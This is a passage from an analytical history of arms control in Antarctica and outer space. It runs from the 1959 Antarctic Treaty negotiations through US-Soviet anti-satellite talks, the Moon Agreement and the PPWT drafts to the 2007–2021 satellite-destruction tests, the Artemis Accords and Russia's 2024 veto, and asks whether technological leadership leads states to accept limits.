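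Donald Quarles, who had written the first satellite policy three years earlier, said everybody would like to exclude the Soviets but agreed that it was impossible. He opposed any agreement that the United States could not enforce, and he doubted that the Soviets would accept the American terms. Dulles thought demilitarizing Antarctica would be enough. He said nobody expected to use it for military purposes soon, but Alaska had also looked worthless when the United States bought it.

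American policy until then had called for a claim to the unclaimed sector. In February the CIA had warned that the Soviets would probably stay away from a conference if the United States made a claim. It thought they would probably come if neither superpower had made a claim and the aim was to keep the military out. It also thought they would probably ignore any regime that other governments set up without them, and carry on. Eisenhower made no claim, and in May 1958 he invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. His *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* presented the proposal as a way to continue the scientific cooperation of the Geophysical Year after it ended that December.

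Diplomats from the twelve countries held about sixty preparatory meetings in Washington over the next sixteen months. The superpowers did much of their bargaining separately. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) describes a lunch at which the Soviet ambassador went through the main issues with Paul Daniels, the American negotiator. After two more talks that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments still disagreed only about which countries could join later and how to settle disputes. The conference opened on 15 October 1959, and the twelve countries signed the treaty on 1 December.

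### Four articles and where they came from

| Article | Rule | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| I | Peaceful purposes only, with no military bases, manoeuvres or weapons tests | An American condition, with Soviet additions |
| IV | Nobody gives up a claim or recognizes one, and nobody makes a new one | Chile's suggestion of 1948, with an American condition |
| V | No nuclear explosions and no disposal of radioactive waste | Argentina, with support from Chile, New Zealand and the Soviet Union |
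| VII | Observers may go anywhere at any time | An American condition, which the Soviets accepted |

Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. "Peaceful" therefore means non-military here, the stricter of the two meanings that governments later disputed with regard to space. The article allows soldiers and military equipment to support research or other peaceful work. Daniels insisted on this because the American programme and several others depended on armed forces for transport. The Navy can carry scientists to Antarctica, but it could not repeat Highjump as a training exercise.

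Article IV leaves every government's legal position unchanged. Australia kept its claim, which the Soviet Union did not have to accept. Nothing either country does while the treaty is in force can create, strengthen or weaken a claim. A Soviet station in the Australian sector therefore did not threaten Australia's title, and Australia did not need to build a station in response.

On the second day of the conference, France tried to remove the clause protecting states that recognize no territorial claims. *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* (Phleger, 1959) reports that the Americans told the French the clause was essential, and it stayed in. The Soviets needed the same protection, so the clause's survival is poor evidence of American power. *Time* noted that for once the superpowers were in thorough agreement.

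According to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, freezing the claims led the seven claimants to insist on Articles I and V. They could no longer enforce their authority over the land and did not want anyone to threaten their home territory from it.

The nuclear ban went further than the United States had planned. The delegations had expected to ban nuclear weapons and nuclear tests. Four days into the conference, according to Americas Quarterly, Argentina surprised them by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions. American scientists were then studying whether nuclear explosives could dig harbors and canals. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* describes a compromise that Argentina and Australia offered in early November, which would have allowed non-military explosions after notice and consultation. The Soviets wanted to end the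 sentence after the word "Antarctica", making the ban complete, but could also accept having no article on the subject. Chile wanted all nuclear testing banned, and New Zealand's first preference was a complete ban.

The final article bans nuclear explosions unless all the states with a vote under the treaty later join an agreement that sets different rules. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, credits Argentina's delegation with doing more than any other to secure this ban, and writes that the United States had not wanted to accept limits in Antarctica that it might oppose elsewhere. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, got the leading nuclear power to accept stricter limits than it had intended, although we can't know whether Argentina would have succeeded without Soviet support.

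Article VII lets each country with a vote name its own citizens as observers, rather than relying on an international agency for inspections. Observers may enter any station at any time, examine its equipment, board ships and aircraft that are unloading, and photograph the continent from the air. Governments must also announce their expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance, so observers know where to look. *The Antarctic System, a Laboratory for International Inspection Regimes* (2023) traces the idea of such inspections, which governments had largely forgotten, to the peace treaties of 1919.

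Eisenhower had expected inspection to be a very difficult problem. The Soviets had long resisted foreign inspectors on their own territory, but in April 1959 a Soviet diplomat agreed with Daniels that the treaty need not limit the number of observers. The most likely reason is that the Soviets had nothing to hide in Antarctica. They still do not seem to have liked inspection. The U.S. Department of State's *Report on the Second Consultative Meeting Under the Antarctic Treaty* describes them in 1962 as friendly and cooperative, but notes that they had avoided mentioning inspection.

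The United States got nearly everything on its list of essential conditions. It did not get compulsory jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice, which was on a second list of things it wanted but could give up. As NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* explains, a dispute goes to the court only if all parties to the dispute agree. Argentina and Chile, worried about their claims, wanted the treaty to last only ten years. The final treaty had no expiry date, but after thirty years any country with a vote could ask for a review conference, which none has done.

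Smaller countries had much more influence in the Antarctic talks than they later had over space. *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* said that the United States should not sign unless the Soviet Union and all seven claimants did. Argentina, one of the claimants, could therefore have blocked the treaty by refusing to sign. In 1966, India wanted a wider ban on weapons in orbit but had no similar leverage.

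### From twelve parties to 56

The treaty came into force in June 1961. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) counted 56 parties. Nobody has built a military base or exploded a nuclear device in Antarctica since the twelve countries signed the treaty.

Governments do use their right of inspection, though unevenly. Australian teams have carried out inspections on 12 occasions since 1963, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. The Lowy Institute counts eleven on-site inspections by all countries in the 2019–20 season. One was at Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, where Australians found much of the site unused. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* reports good compliance that season, but also that nobody had inspected Molodezhnaya on the ground since 1983. A check every 37 years would hardly deter a government that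 badly wanted to cheat, and the system has worked partly because governments have had so little reason to do so.

Minerals were a harder test because they might be worth money. The U.S. Department of State reported that during talks in the 1970s, the American delegation could not get the other governments to promise equal access for mining anywhere on the continent. In 1988 the treaty countries finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. The next year Australia and France announced that they would not ratify the convention, which could not come into force without them, and proposed a ban on mining instead.

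The 1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The United States had signed the mining convention, and in June 1991 it held up the protocol because it wanted an easier way to lift the ban later. It signed that October, after the other governments had added a limited right to withdraw. The Soviet Union was about to collapse, and the United States was unusually strong relative to other countries. It still accepted a rule that Australia and France had proposed and that it had not wanted at first. From 2048, any country with a vote can call a conference to review the ban, but the ban does not expire that year.

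Recent disputes are mostly about fishing. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) reports that governments left their October meeting in Hobart, Australia, without creating new marine reserves or revising fishing rules. *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026) says that China and Russia had blocked such reserves for a decade, and that China is now trying to rewrite the conservation rules in ways that resemble Russian proposals. Because decisions need consensus, one or two governments can block a new rule, and it is also hard for any government to weaken existing ones.

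The Strategist (2026) argues that the major powers are losing interest in the treaty system, citing the number of working papers, in which countries propose action. The United States submitted four in 2024, none in 2025 and four in 2026. Over the same years, Russia submitted three, two and one, and China submitted one, one and none. These numbers are small enough that they could reflect little more than what each delegation had ready. There were also some signs of continued interest in 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, which hosted that year's meeting in Hiroshima, says the parties welcomed the report of an American inspection in January. *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the parties then published the minutes unusually early, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea.

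The most direct strain on Article I comes from space activity. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) describes Chinese research facilities in Antarctica as important in China's rivalry with the United States in space, and suggests that China may turn to Antarctic minerals after 2048. A ground station that collects data from weather satellites could also serve military satellites, and an inspector who sees the antenna may not be able to find out who uses the data.

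### What the American lead bought

The United States was ahead in Antarctica in both 1948 and 1959, so its lead cannot explain why it failed to get an agreement the first time and succeeded the second. Between the two attempts, it changed its offer by no longer asking the claimants to share sovereignty, dropping its own plan to claim territory, and inviting the Soviets.

A supporter of Kennedy could reply, with some justification, that the United States could call a conference only because it had so many people and ships in Antarctica. India had no station there, and its 1956 proposal to put Antarctica on the UN agenda failed. But the twelve governments were at the conference because their scientists had worked in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year. They included Belgium and South Africa, neither of which was a leader there, and the Soviet Union gained as much from its five bases as the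 United States did from its larger effort.

The United States got most of what it wanted in 1959, but the Soviets wanted much the same things. Under the treaty, the United States gave up a claim it had been preparing to make and the freedom to train its forces on the ice, but no weapons. Dulles considered how the continent might be used in twenty years or more, so he was partly trying to lock in rules for the future, but he was mainly trying to limit a Soviet presence he could not remove.

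The Antarctic Treaty's rules have outlasted the Soviet Union, and the parties added to them in 1991 without American leadership. The treaty supports the early law-making explanation more than the Outer Space Treaty does, because Argentina and Chile changed the substance of the agreement. The view that neither superpower had much to gain explains why both were willing to accept those changes.

### From the ice to the Moon

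Herman Phleger, the head of the American delegation, told Congress that the Antarctic Treaty was a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space. Eisenhower cited it as the example to follow when he proposed rules for celestial bodies at the United Nations in September 1960. Musto finds that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests in nearly the same language as the Antarctic Treaty. Its drafters left out the earlier treaty's general phrase about "any measures of a military nature", so the later text is narrower. Because nobody had made territorial claims on celestial bodies, they could also forbid such claims rather than freeze them.

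The 1967 drafters applied the Antarctic rules to the Moon but not to orbit.

| | Antarctica, 1959 | The Moon, 1967 | Earth orbit, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use when governments signed | None of importance | None | Spy and navigation satellites |
| Territorial claims | Seven, now frozen | None allowed | None allowed |
| Weapons ban | All weapons tests and military measures | All weapons tests, bases and manoeuvres | Weapons of mass destruction only |
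| Inspection | Anywhere, at any time | Visits to bases, with notice and reciprocity | None |

The same two governments negotiated the rules for the Moon and for orbit in the same months, with the same balance of power between them. Technological leadership therefore cannot explain why the rules differ, but the difference in military value between the Moon and orbit can. Inspection may not be a separate cause, because governments admit inspectors most readily where they have least to hide.

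Soon afterwards, negotiations over the seabed followed the same pattern. Musto records that the Soviets wanted to keep all military activity off the ocean floor, as in Antarctica, but the Americans held out for a ban on nuclear weapons alone, which they said would be easier to enforce. The United States also used networks of microphones on the seabed to track Soviet submarines. The 1971 Seabed Treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

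## What the United States did with a larger lead, 1977 to 2014

The Outer Space Treaty left conventional weapons in orbit legal. Between 1977 and 2014, other governments made most of the proposals for new limits, and the United States turned nearly all of them down. The main exception came in the late 1970s and concerned a weapon in which the United States was behind. If technological leadership lets a country set peaceful rules, the United States should have set most of them after it beat the Soviet Union to the Moon in 1969. Its best chance came after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when no other country came close to it in space.

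### The ban that Americans wanted

By 1977 the Soviets had a working anti-satellite weapon, which they had tested from 1968 to 1971 and again starting in 1976. It went into orbit near its target, reached it within one or two orbits and exploded, scattering fragments. The United States had nothing comparable. The Air Force had kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on Johnston Island only until 1970, according to *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), a chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

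President Gerald Ford's advisers doubted that diplomacy could solve the problem. In 1976 a White House panel, whose conclusions the U.S. Department of State has published, found that nobody could verify a ban on possessing anti-satellite weapons, and that if the United States built none, only the Soviets would have one in a crisis. Two days before he left office, Ford ordered the Pentagon to acquire a non-nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Jimmy Carter kept the programme going, but in March 1977 he proposed that both countries give up the ability to destroy observation satellites. Black notes that Carter later approved a schedule of tests to gain leverage in the talks.

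Carter's officials found a ban on anti-satellite weapons harder to design than they had expected. In late 1977, Walter Slocombe told the secretary of defense in *Information Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* that cheating offered "potentially large payoffs from small violations". A few hidden anti-satellite weapons could matter a great deal because each superpower relied on a small number of important satellites, whereas Kennedy's advisers had not worried about a few hidden bombs in orbit. Slocombe also warned that the United States would be negotiating from "relative inferiority". According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Carter's advisers ordered a study in February 1978 of whether to accept a treaty that preserved the Soviet advantage or wait until more testing had made the two sides equal.

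American and Soviet negotiators met in Helsinki in June 1978, then in Bern and Vienna in the first half of 1979. Robert Buchheim led the American delegation. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria*, Buchheim (1979) reported a long argument with his Soviet counterpart, Oleg Khlestov, over what each side could do in an emergency. The Americans wanted a complete ban on damaging, destroying or moving the other side's satellites. Khlestov wanted an exception for satellites that committed "hostile acts". He argued that a country might have only minutes or hours to respond, whereas withdrawing from the treaty would take weeks or months. Buchheim replied that the exception would approve in advance the acts the treaty was meant to prevent. He could not take seriously the idea of a satellite that might suddenly "devour the whole city of Cleveland", because the Americans would see the Soviets building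 it.

Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, told the Soviet ambassador on 17 May that the exception would make the agreement "hollow". But he also welcomed the Soviet response to an American proposal to suspend tests, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*, and the delegations had begun work on a joint text. Another obstacle, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its records of the talks, was that the Soviets insisted any agreement cover the American space shuttle. In June, Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to keep looking for a settlement, according to the American Presidency Project's *Vienna Summit Meeting Joint U.S.-U.S.S.R. Communiqué* (1979). The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the talks never resumed.

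The Russian historians Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons*, think American diplomats had to win Soviet concessions without offering anything equivalent. That is a little harsh, since the Americans were offering to halt a programme that might have produced a better weapon. But they had not yet tested that weapon, and a promise to stop developing it was worth less than a weapon that already worked. This part of the record supports Kennedy, because being behind seems to have weakened the American position.

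At the same summit, Carter and Brezhnev did agree to ban one space weapon. SALT II, their treaty on long-range nuclear forces, prohibited developing, testing or deploying fractional orbital missiles, which closed the loophole the Soviets had used to keep FOBS. The two countries' nuclear arsenals were roughly equal at the time. The Senate never approved SALT II, but the superpowers repeated the ban in a 1991 treaty, after the Soviets had retired the weapon.

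### A Moon treaty without the Moon powers

The American lead was much clearer on the Moon, where only Americans had ever walked. In July 1970 Argentina proposed a treaty making lunar resources the "common heritage of mankind", which would give every country some claim to share in the benefits. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) traces the negotiations through UN records. The Soviets resisted most strongly, objecting that Soviet civil law had no concept of "heritage". The Americans accepted a form of shared interest in different words. In 1972 they proposed that governments give sixty days' notice of any mission to the Moon or another celestial body, but the Soviets opposed this and it failed. The treaty does cover other celestial bodies, as the Americans wanted, although the Soviets had wanted to limit it to the Moon.

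The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement without a vote in December 1979. It requires its parties to set up an international system to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible. Fukushima and Akiyama argue that developing countries, whose numbers on COPUOS had grown, pushed the agreement through despite the superpowers' reservations. But either superpower could have blocked the text in COPUOS. Carter's government favored the agreement, according to *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982) in L5 News, a magazine that campaigned against it.

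The decisive American opposition came from outside the government. The L-5 Society (1979), a group of about 3,500 enthusiasts for living and working in space, told Congress that the agreement would shut out private enterprise. United Technologies, a large aerospace company, ran newspaper advertisements warning that the agreement would have the effect of "socializing the moon" (Christian Science Monitor, *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*). Supporters replied that it left the rules on mining for later (Multinational Monitor, 1980). By March 1980, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980), five members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had serious reservations about the agreement's chances. Carter put it on hold, and Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, never sent it to the Senate.

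Oran Young's argument about uncertainty helps explain the difference from 1967. By 1979 American companies could reasonably expect to be among the first to mine the Moon, so they saw a promise to share as a loss. The US government's refusal to join did a lot to make the agreement marginal, but the Soviets did not join either. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties, without the United States, Russia or China.

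### The superpowers change sides

In the early 1980s the United States was developing an anti-satellite weapon that looked better than the Soviet one. A fighter aircraft would climb steeply and fire a missile, which would release a small device to home in on a satellite and destroy it by collision. The American weapon could strike within minutes, whereas the Soviets had to wait for the target's orbit to pass near their launch site.

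The Soviets now began asking for a treaty. Their 1981 draft would have banned all weapons in orbit but left both sides free to build anti-satellite weapons on the ground. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as others also held back. He told visiting American senators that he was ready to eliminate existing systems. A new Soviet draft that month would have banned all testing of anti-satellite weapons and required states to destroy those they had.

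American critics had reasonable objections to the offer. Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs* called the promise a sham because only the Soviets had a working system, so a freeze would favor them. The draft did not define an anti-satellite system, even though some missile defenses could also destroy satellites. The draft would have banned military use of crewed spacecraft, including the shuttle, on which the United States planned to launch many of its military satellites.

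A ban would also have blocked space-based missile defences that the United States wanted to build. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on how to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Some of the proposed weapons were lasers and interceptors in orbit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which the superpowers had signed at a time of rough nuclear parity, already prohibited them from developing, testing or deploying missile defences in space. The Heritage Foundation's *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival* (1984) opposed a wider ban on space weapons partly because it would stop the United States from deploying Reagan's defences.

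In March 1984 the government told Congress that it had found no further agreement on military activities in space that would be in the overall American interest. It cited the difficulty of verification and the threat from Soviet satellites that could help target American forces. Inspection could not have resolved the second objection, because the United States wanted to be able to destroy those satellites in a war.

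That summer each side proposed talks on terms the other would not accept. The Soviets wanted both countries to stop testing as soon as talks opened, and the Americans wanted to discuss nuclear missiles as well. In January 1985 they agreed to negotiate on nuclear and space weapons together. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine its work on space defences to the laboratory for ten years, but Reagan refused.

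The missile defence programme may have helped bring about nuclear arms control, since the Soviets feared American technology and were willing to give up a lot to restrain it. Black writes that the talks helped to produce deep nuclear cuts but no substantive agreement on space. Historians disagree about how much credit for the cuts belongs to Reagan's programme and how much to Gorbachev's own wish to end the arms race. Reagan chose to keep the American lead rather than trade limits on it for Soviet concessions.

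### Alone at the top

After the Cold War, President Bill Clinton saw no reason to seek a ban on anti-satellite weapons. His 1996 space policy called for the means to ensure American "freedom of action in space", within existing treaties. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN's main forum for negotiating arms treaties, ran a committee on preventing an arms race in outer space (PAROS) from 1985 to 1994 but did not renew it after that. The conference works by consensus, and the United States was only partly to blame for the deadlock. China refused to let talks begin on a treaty the Americans wanted to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons unless talks on space weapons went ahead too.

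In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not stop it. Bush's missile defences were on land and at sea, but the withdrawal also ended the only treaty ban on putting conventional missile defences in orbit. By then Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been when it agreed to the ban as the United States' equal.

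Three years later the United States hardened its position on the UN General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. It had abstained for some years, but on 25 October 2005 it voted against the resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The United Nations' *Prevention of an arms race in outer space* (2005) records 160 votes in favor, one against and an abstention by Israel. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia were among the 160. In the full Assembly the vote was 180 to 2, according to the Acronym Institute.

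The United Nations' *Prevention of Outer Space Arms Race, Mediterranean Security Among Issues* (2005) reports that the American delegate said there was no arms race in space and therefore no problem for arms control to solve. She added that peaceful purposes included "appropriate defence activities". Her first point had some force in 2005, when no country had destroyed a satellite in a test for twenty years. But the absence of such tests would also have made it a convenient time to agree on limits. The resolution invited the Geneva conference to set up a committee but imposed no limits itself. It also called for measures with effective verification, so the United States could not object that it ignored the need to detect cheating.

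### The Russian and Chinese draft

In February 2008 Russia and China gave the Geneva conference a draft treaty, the PPWT, that would have barred states from placing any weapon in space and from using or threatening force against objects there. They submitted a revised version in June 2014. The United States raised serious objections and rejected both.

The United States argued, first, that the draft's definition of a weapon would not work. It covered devices produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects. That depends on the builder's intent, which nobody can see from the ground. An owner could also build a satellite for repairs and later use it as a weapon. A broad definition would ban useful machines, while a narrow one would allow weapons that their owners called something else.

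The draft also had no means of verification. The 2008 text left verification to a possible later protocol, and the revision acknowledged the need for it more clearly but again postponed it. States could have developed orbital weapons and stored them on the ground, ready to launch, without breaking the treaty. An inspector would have had to examine satellites before launch, which would expose military secrets, or judge them from a distance once they were in orbit.

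The most damaging objection was that the draft banned attacks on other countries' satellites but not the building, testing or deployment of ground-launched missiles for such attacks. China had successfully tested one in January 2007. The treaty would therefore have let China keep its new weapon while ruling out the orbital defences that interested some Americans. The Soviet draft of 1981 had the same gap.

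Critics thought the United States was using these flaws as an excuse. The Carnegie Council's *An Agenda for Obama* (2009) argued that American governments of both parties had stalled serious talks since 1981 to keep every military option open. It conceded that a verifiable ban would be "hellishly difficult to negotiate", but held that the United States was far enough ahead to spend a few years finding out whether Russia and China meant what they said. Bush's 2006 space policy supports the critics' view, since it committed the United States to oppose new legal restrictions on its access to or use of space in general, not only those in flawed drafts.

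The 1983 Soviet proposal is also awkward for the American case, because it covered ground-launched weapons and the United States would not negotiate on it either. The United States did not offer the Geneva conference its own treaty to fill the gap in the PPWT.

### Did the most capable state want limits least?

The table sets out which countries wanted limits on weapons and which were ahead in the weapons concerned.

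| Limit | Who was ahead | Who wanted it | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking satellites, 1978–79 | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet Union, without a broad exception |
| Ban on anti-satellite weapons, 1983 | Soviet Union in working weapons, United States in the next generation | Soviet Union | United States |
| ABM Treaty's ban on missile defences in space, 2001–02 | United States | Russia | United States |
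| PPWT's ban on weapons in space, 2008 and 2014 | United States | Russia and China | United States |

In each case the country that was ahead, or expected to be, was less willing to accept the limit. This fits the earlier example, which used invented numbers to show why a leader might refuse a ban. America's rivals behaved the same way. Russia and China wanted to ban weapons in orbit, which the United States was best placed to build, but not ground-launched missiles, where China was catching up.

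There are only four cases, and other things changed between them. Carter wanted arms control much more than Reagan did, so the American reversal after 1979 may have resulted as much from an election as from technology. Policy also shifted while the lead stayed large. Barack Obama's government returned to abstaining on the PAROS resolution in 2009. In its 2010 space policy, it said it would consider fair and verifiable arms control, but it still turned down the 2014 draft.

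A lead in satellites also gives a country a reason to want limits on anti-satellite weapons, because it has more to lose in an attack. In 1978 the United States had such a lead but no weapon to match the Soviet one, and it asked for a ban. By the time its own weapons had improved, it relied on satellites even more, yet its governments mostly preferred not to restrict themselves.

Congress limited the Reagan administration's testing of anti-satellite weapons. For 1985 it allowed no more than three tests against objects in space, and none before March. That September an American missile destroyed an ageing American satellite. In December Congress banned further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviets kept to their own moratorium, and it renewed the ban until the Air Force cancelled the programme in 1988. The Soviets had last tested their weapon in 1982. Both superpowers therefore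 refrained from such tests for several years without a treaty, although the United States had just shown that it had the better technology. This is the best evidence that a leading state can choose restraint. But the restraint depended on the Soviets doing the same, and Congress had to impose it on Reagan, who did not want it.

By 2014 no government had openly stationed a weapon in orbit, either. (The Soviets had secretly mounted a gun on a space station in 1974.) Political restraint probably played some part, as it had in the 1960s, but cost seems to have mattered more. In 1993 Clinton's government abandoned plans for interceptors in orbit, and Bush's did not follow an official commission's advice to develop weapons that operate in space. The Carnegie Council article, which is hostile to American policy, says most advocates of such weapons had accepted that building them was too difficult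 and expensive for the foreseeable future.

The 1990s were probably the best time for the United States to try to lock in peaceful rules. Russia was too poor to compete, China had not yet tested an anti-satellite weapon, and the United States had more satellites to protect than anyone else. Talks might still have failed over definitions or inspections. But Clinton's officials did not try, and with no close rival, they had little reason to make concessions.

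## Voluntary rules and weapons in orbit, 2007 to 2026

On 11 January 2007 China fired a missile at Fengyun-1C, one of its own ageing weather satellites, and destroyed it about 865 kilometres above the Earth. Nobody had destroyed a satellite in a test since the United States did so in 1985. The United States could no longer seek limits before China had such a weapon. It still did not propose a treaty, but over the next fifteen years it came to support voluntary rules, which it hoped to spread by setting an example and persuading friendly governments to join.

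### Four tests and their wreckage

A fragment in low orbit can strike a satellite coming from another direction at ten kilometres a second or more. At ten kilometres a second, a one-kilogram piece carries 50 million joules, about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Even a piece the size of a marble, too small for most radars to track, can disable a satellite.

How long the pieces stay in orbit depends mainly on their height. At a few hundred kilometres, the air is still dense enough to slow them, and most fall and burn up within months or a few years. At 865 kilometres, the air is so thin that many will stay up for decades.

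| Date | Country | Height of the target | Fragments large enough to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China | About 865 km | More than 3,000 |
| February 2008 | United States | About 250 km | About 170 |
| March 2019 | India | About 280 km | About 130 |
| November 2021 | Russia | About 480 km | More than 1,500 |

The American government said it destroyed one of its own satellites in 2008 to stop a tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground. It used a ship-based interceptor designed for missile defence, so the operation also showed that such interceptors can destroy satellites.

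The Russian test endangered the seven astronauts on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, who took shelter in their capsules as the wreckage passed. This counts against Moltz's view that the superpowers learned restraint from the damage they did to space in the 1960s. Russia had known about such damage for decades and still went ahead with its own cosmonauts in orbit nearby.

### The promise of April 2022

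Five months later, on 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. These missiles climb from the Earth to their targets without going into orbit first. She asked other governments to make the same promise.

A promise this narrow avoids two problems that troubled earlier proposals. Nobody has to decide whether a repair satellite is a weapon, because the rule covers an act rather than a type of object. Violations are also easy to detect, since several countries' radars would pick up a new cloud of fragments within hours.

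In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. The United States, which in 2005 had cast the only vote against a space resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, now led a majority about as large as the one it had opposed. But the other three countries that have destroyed satellites did not support the resolution. China and Russia voted against it (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons*, 2026), and India abstained.

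The list of countries that made the promise shows the same weakness, because most of the 37 that had joined by the end of 2023 had no anti-satellite missile and no plans to build one. Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France were among those that followed the United States in 2022, and the European Union's members made the commitment jointly the next year.

The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. It kept its missiles and its freedom to use them in a war, and it could still practise against targets that leave no lasting wreckage. It also owned more than half of the world's working satellites, so it had more to lose from debris than any other country. China and Russia complained, correctly, that the resolution did not restrict the weapons themselves. That suited the United States, which had already shown that its missile would work.

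Nobody has destroyed a satellite in a missile test since Russia did in 2021, according to Smith's *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (2026). The pledge may deserve some credit, but China had already gone fifteen years without destroying another satellite when Harris announced it, and a country has less reason to repeat a test after showing that its missile works.

### A coalition for the Moon

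The United States had tried a different method for the Moon in October 2020, when it and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles named after NASA's programme to return astronauts there. Signatories promise to explore for peaceful purposes, publish their scientific data, help astronauts in distress, build equipment compatible with other countries' systems and dispose safely of old spacecraft. Much of this restates the Outer Space Treaty.

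Two provisions go further. Under the first, extracting resources does "not inherently constitute national appropriation", which the treaty forbids. Most delegations probably held this view in 1967, but they never settled the question. The second lets countries announce "safety zones" around their operations and ask others to consult them before doing anything there that might interfere. A zone should be temporary and no larger than the work requires, and signatories must still respect everyone's right of free access.

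About 60 countries had signed the Artemis Accords by the start of 2026. The number was still growing that September, when the calendar on Smith's site listed a signing by Djibouti. Saudi Arabia signed in 2022 and gave notice a few months later that it was leaving the Moon Agreement, which treats lunar resources as shared. This is as clear a case as any in the record of a government changing its position to follow the leading space power.

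The Accords fit Gilpin's account of leadership well. The United States leads a Moon programme that other governments want to join, and they must sign the Accords to take part. It wrote most of the text with a few partners and offered it to everyone else largely unchanged. But most signatories have no prospect of mining the Moon, so they give up nothing today by agreeing that mining is lawful.

Russia objected to the method as well as the contents. In 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then the head of its space agency, compared the American plan to the invasion of Iraq, with a "coalition of the willing" bypassing the United Nations. Commentators in Chinese state media likened it to colonial land-grabbing. China had little chance of joining anyway, because since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with China unless the agency first meets special conditions. In 2021 Russia and China agreed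 to build their own lunar research station.

The complaint about land is partly right. The best sites near the Moon's south pole, with long hours of sunlight and ice nearby, are small and few. A country that reached one first and announced a zone around it could keep others away for years without claiming to own anything. The United States accepted few immediate burdens beyond publishing data and giving notice of its work. But China plans to land astronauts by 2030 and could announce a zone on the same reasoning. If it reaches the best sites first, the precedent could work against the United States.

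### Russia's veto

In February 2024, American officials said Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would carry a nuclear warhead in orbit. Russia denied it. The United States and Japan then asked the Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and to call on states not to develop weapons designed to violate it. On 24 April, thirteen of the fifteen members voted for the resolution, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

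The Soviet draft of 1966 had introduced this ban into the treaty negotiations. Russia explained its veto by saying that the resolution singled out weapons that were already illegal and ignored all others. With China, it had proposed an amendment calling for a ban on every kind of weapon in space, but this won only seven votes. The veto changed no one's legal obligations, and Russia maintained that it still honored the treaty. But a government not planning such a weapon would have given up very little by voting yes.

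If the American allegation is right, it suggests that the ban lasted so long partly because neither superpower much wanted a nuclear weapon in orbit in 1967. Planners in the 1960s considered such a weapon a poor way to attack a city, and it still is, but it could be an effective way to attack satellites. By 2024 the American company SpaceX had more than 5,000 communications satellites in low orbit, some of which served Ukraine's army. Shooting them down one at a time would be hopeless, but radiation from a single nuclear explosion could disable many of them. Radiation from Starfish Prime disabled satellites in 1962, when far fewer were in orbit. An explosion would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, but Russia has far fewer to lose than the United States. Russia may therefore now find such a weapon attractive, which would weaken the ban.

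### Interceptors in orbit

The United States was meanwhile returning to the idea of interceptors in orbit, which Reagan had promoted and Clinton had dropped. President Donald Trump's Golden Dome programme would use them to destroy missiles in flight. The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the Pentagon's projected cost at about $185 billion over the first ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty. The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to twelve companies and hopes for a first test in 2028.

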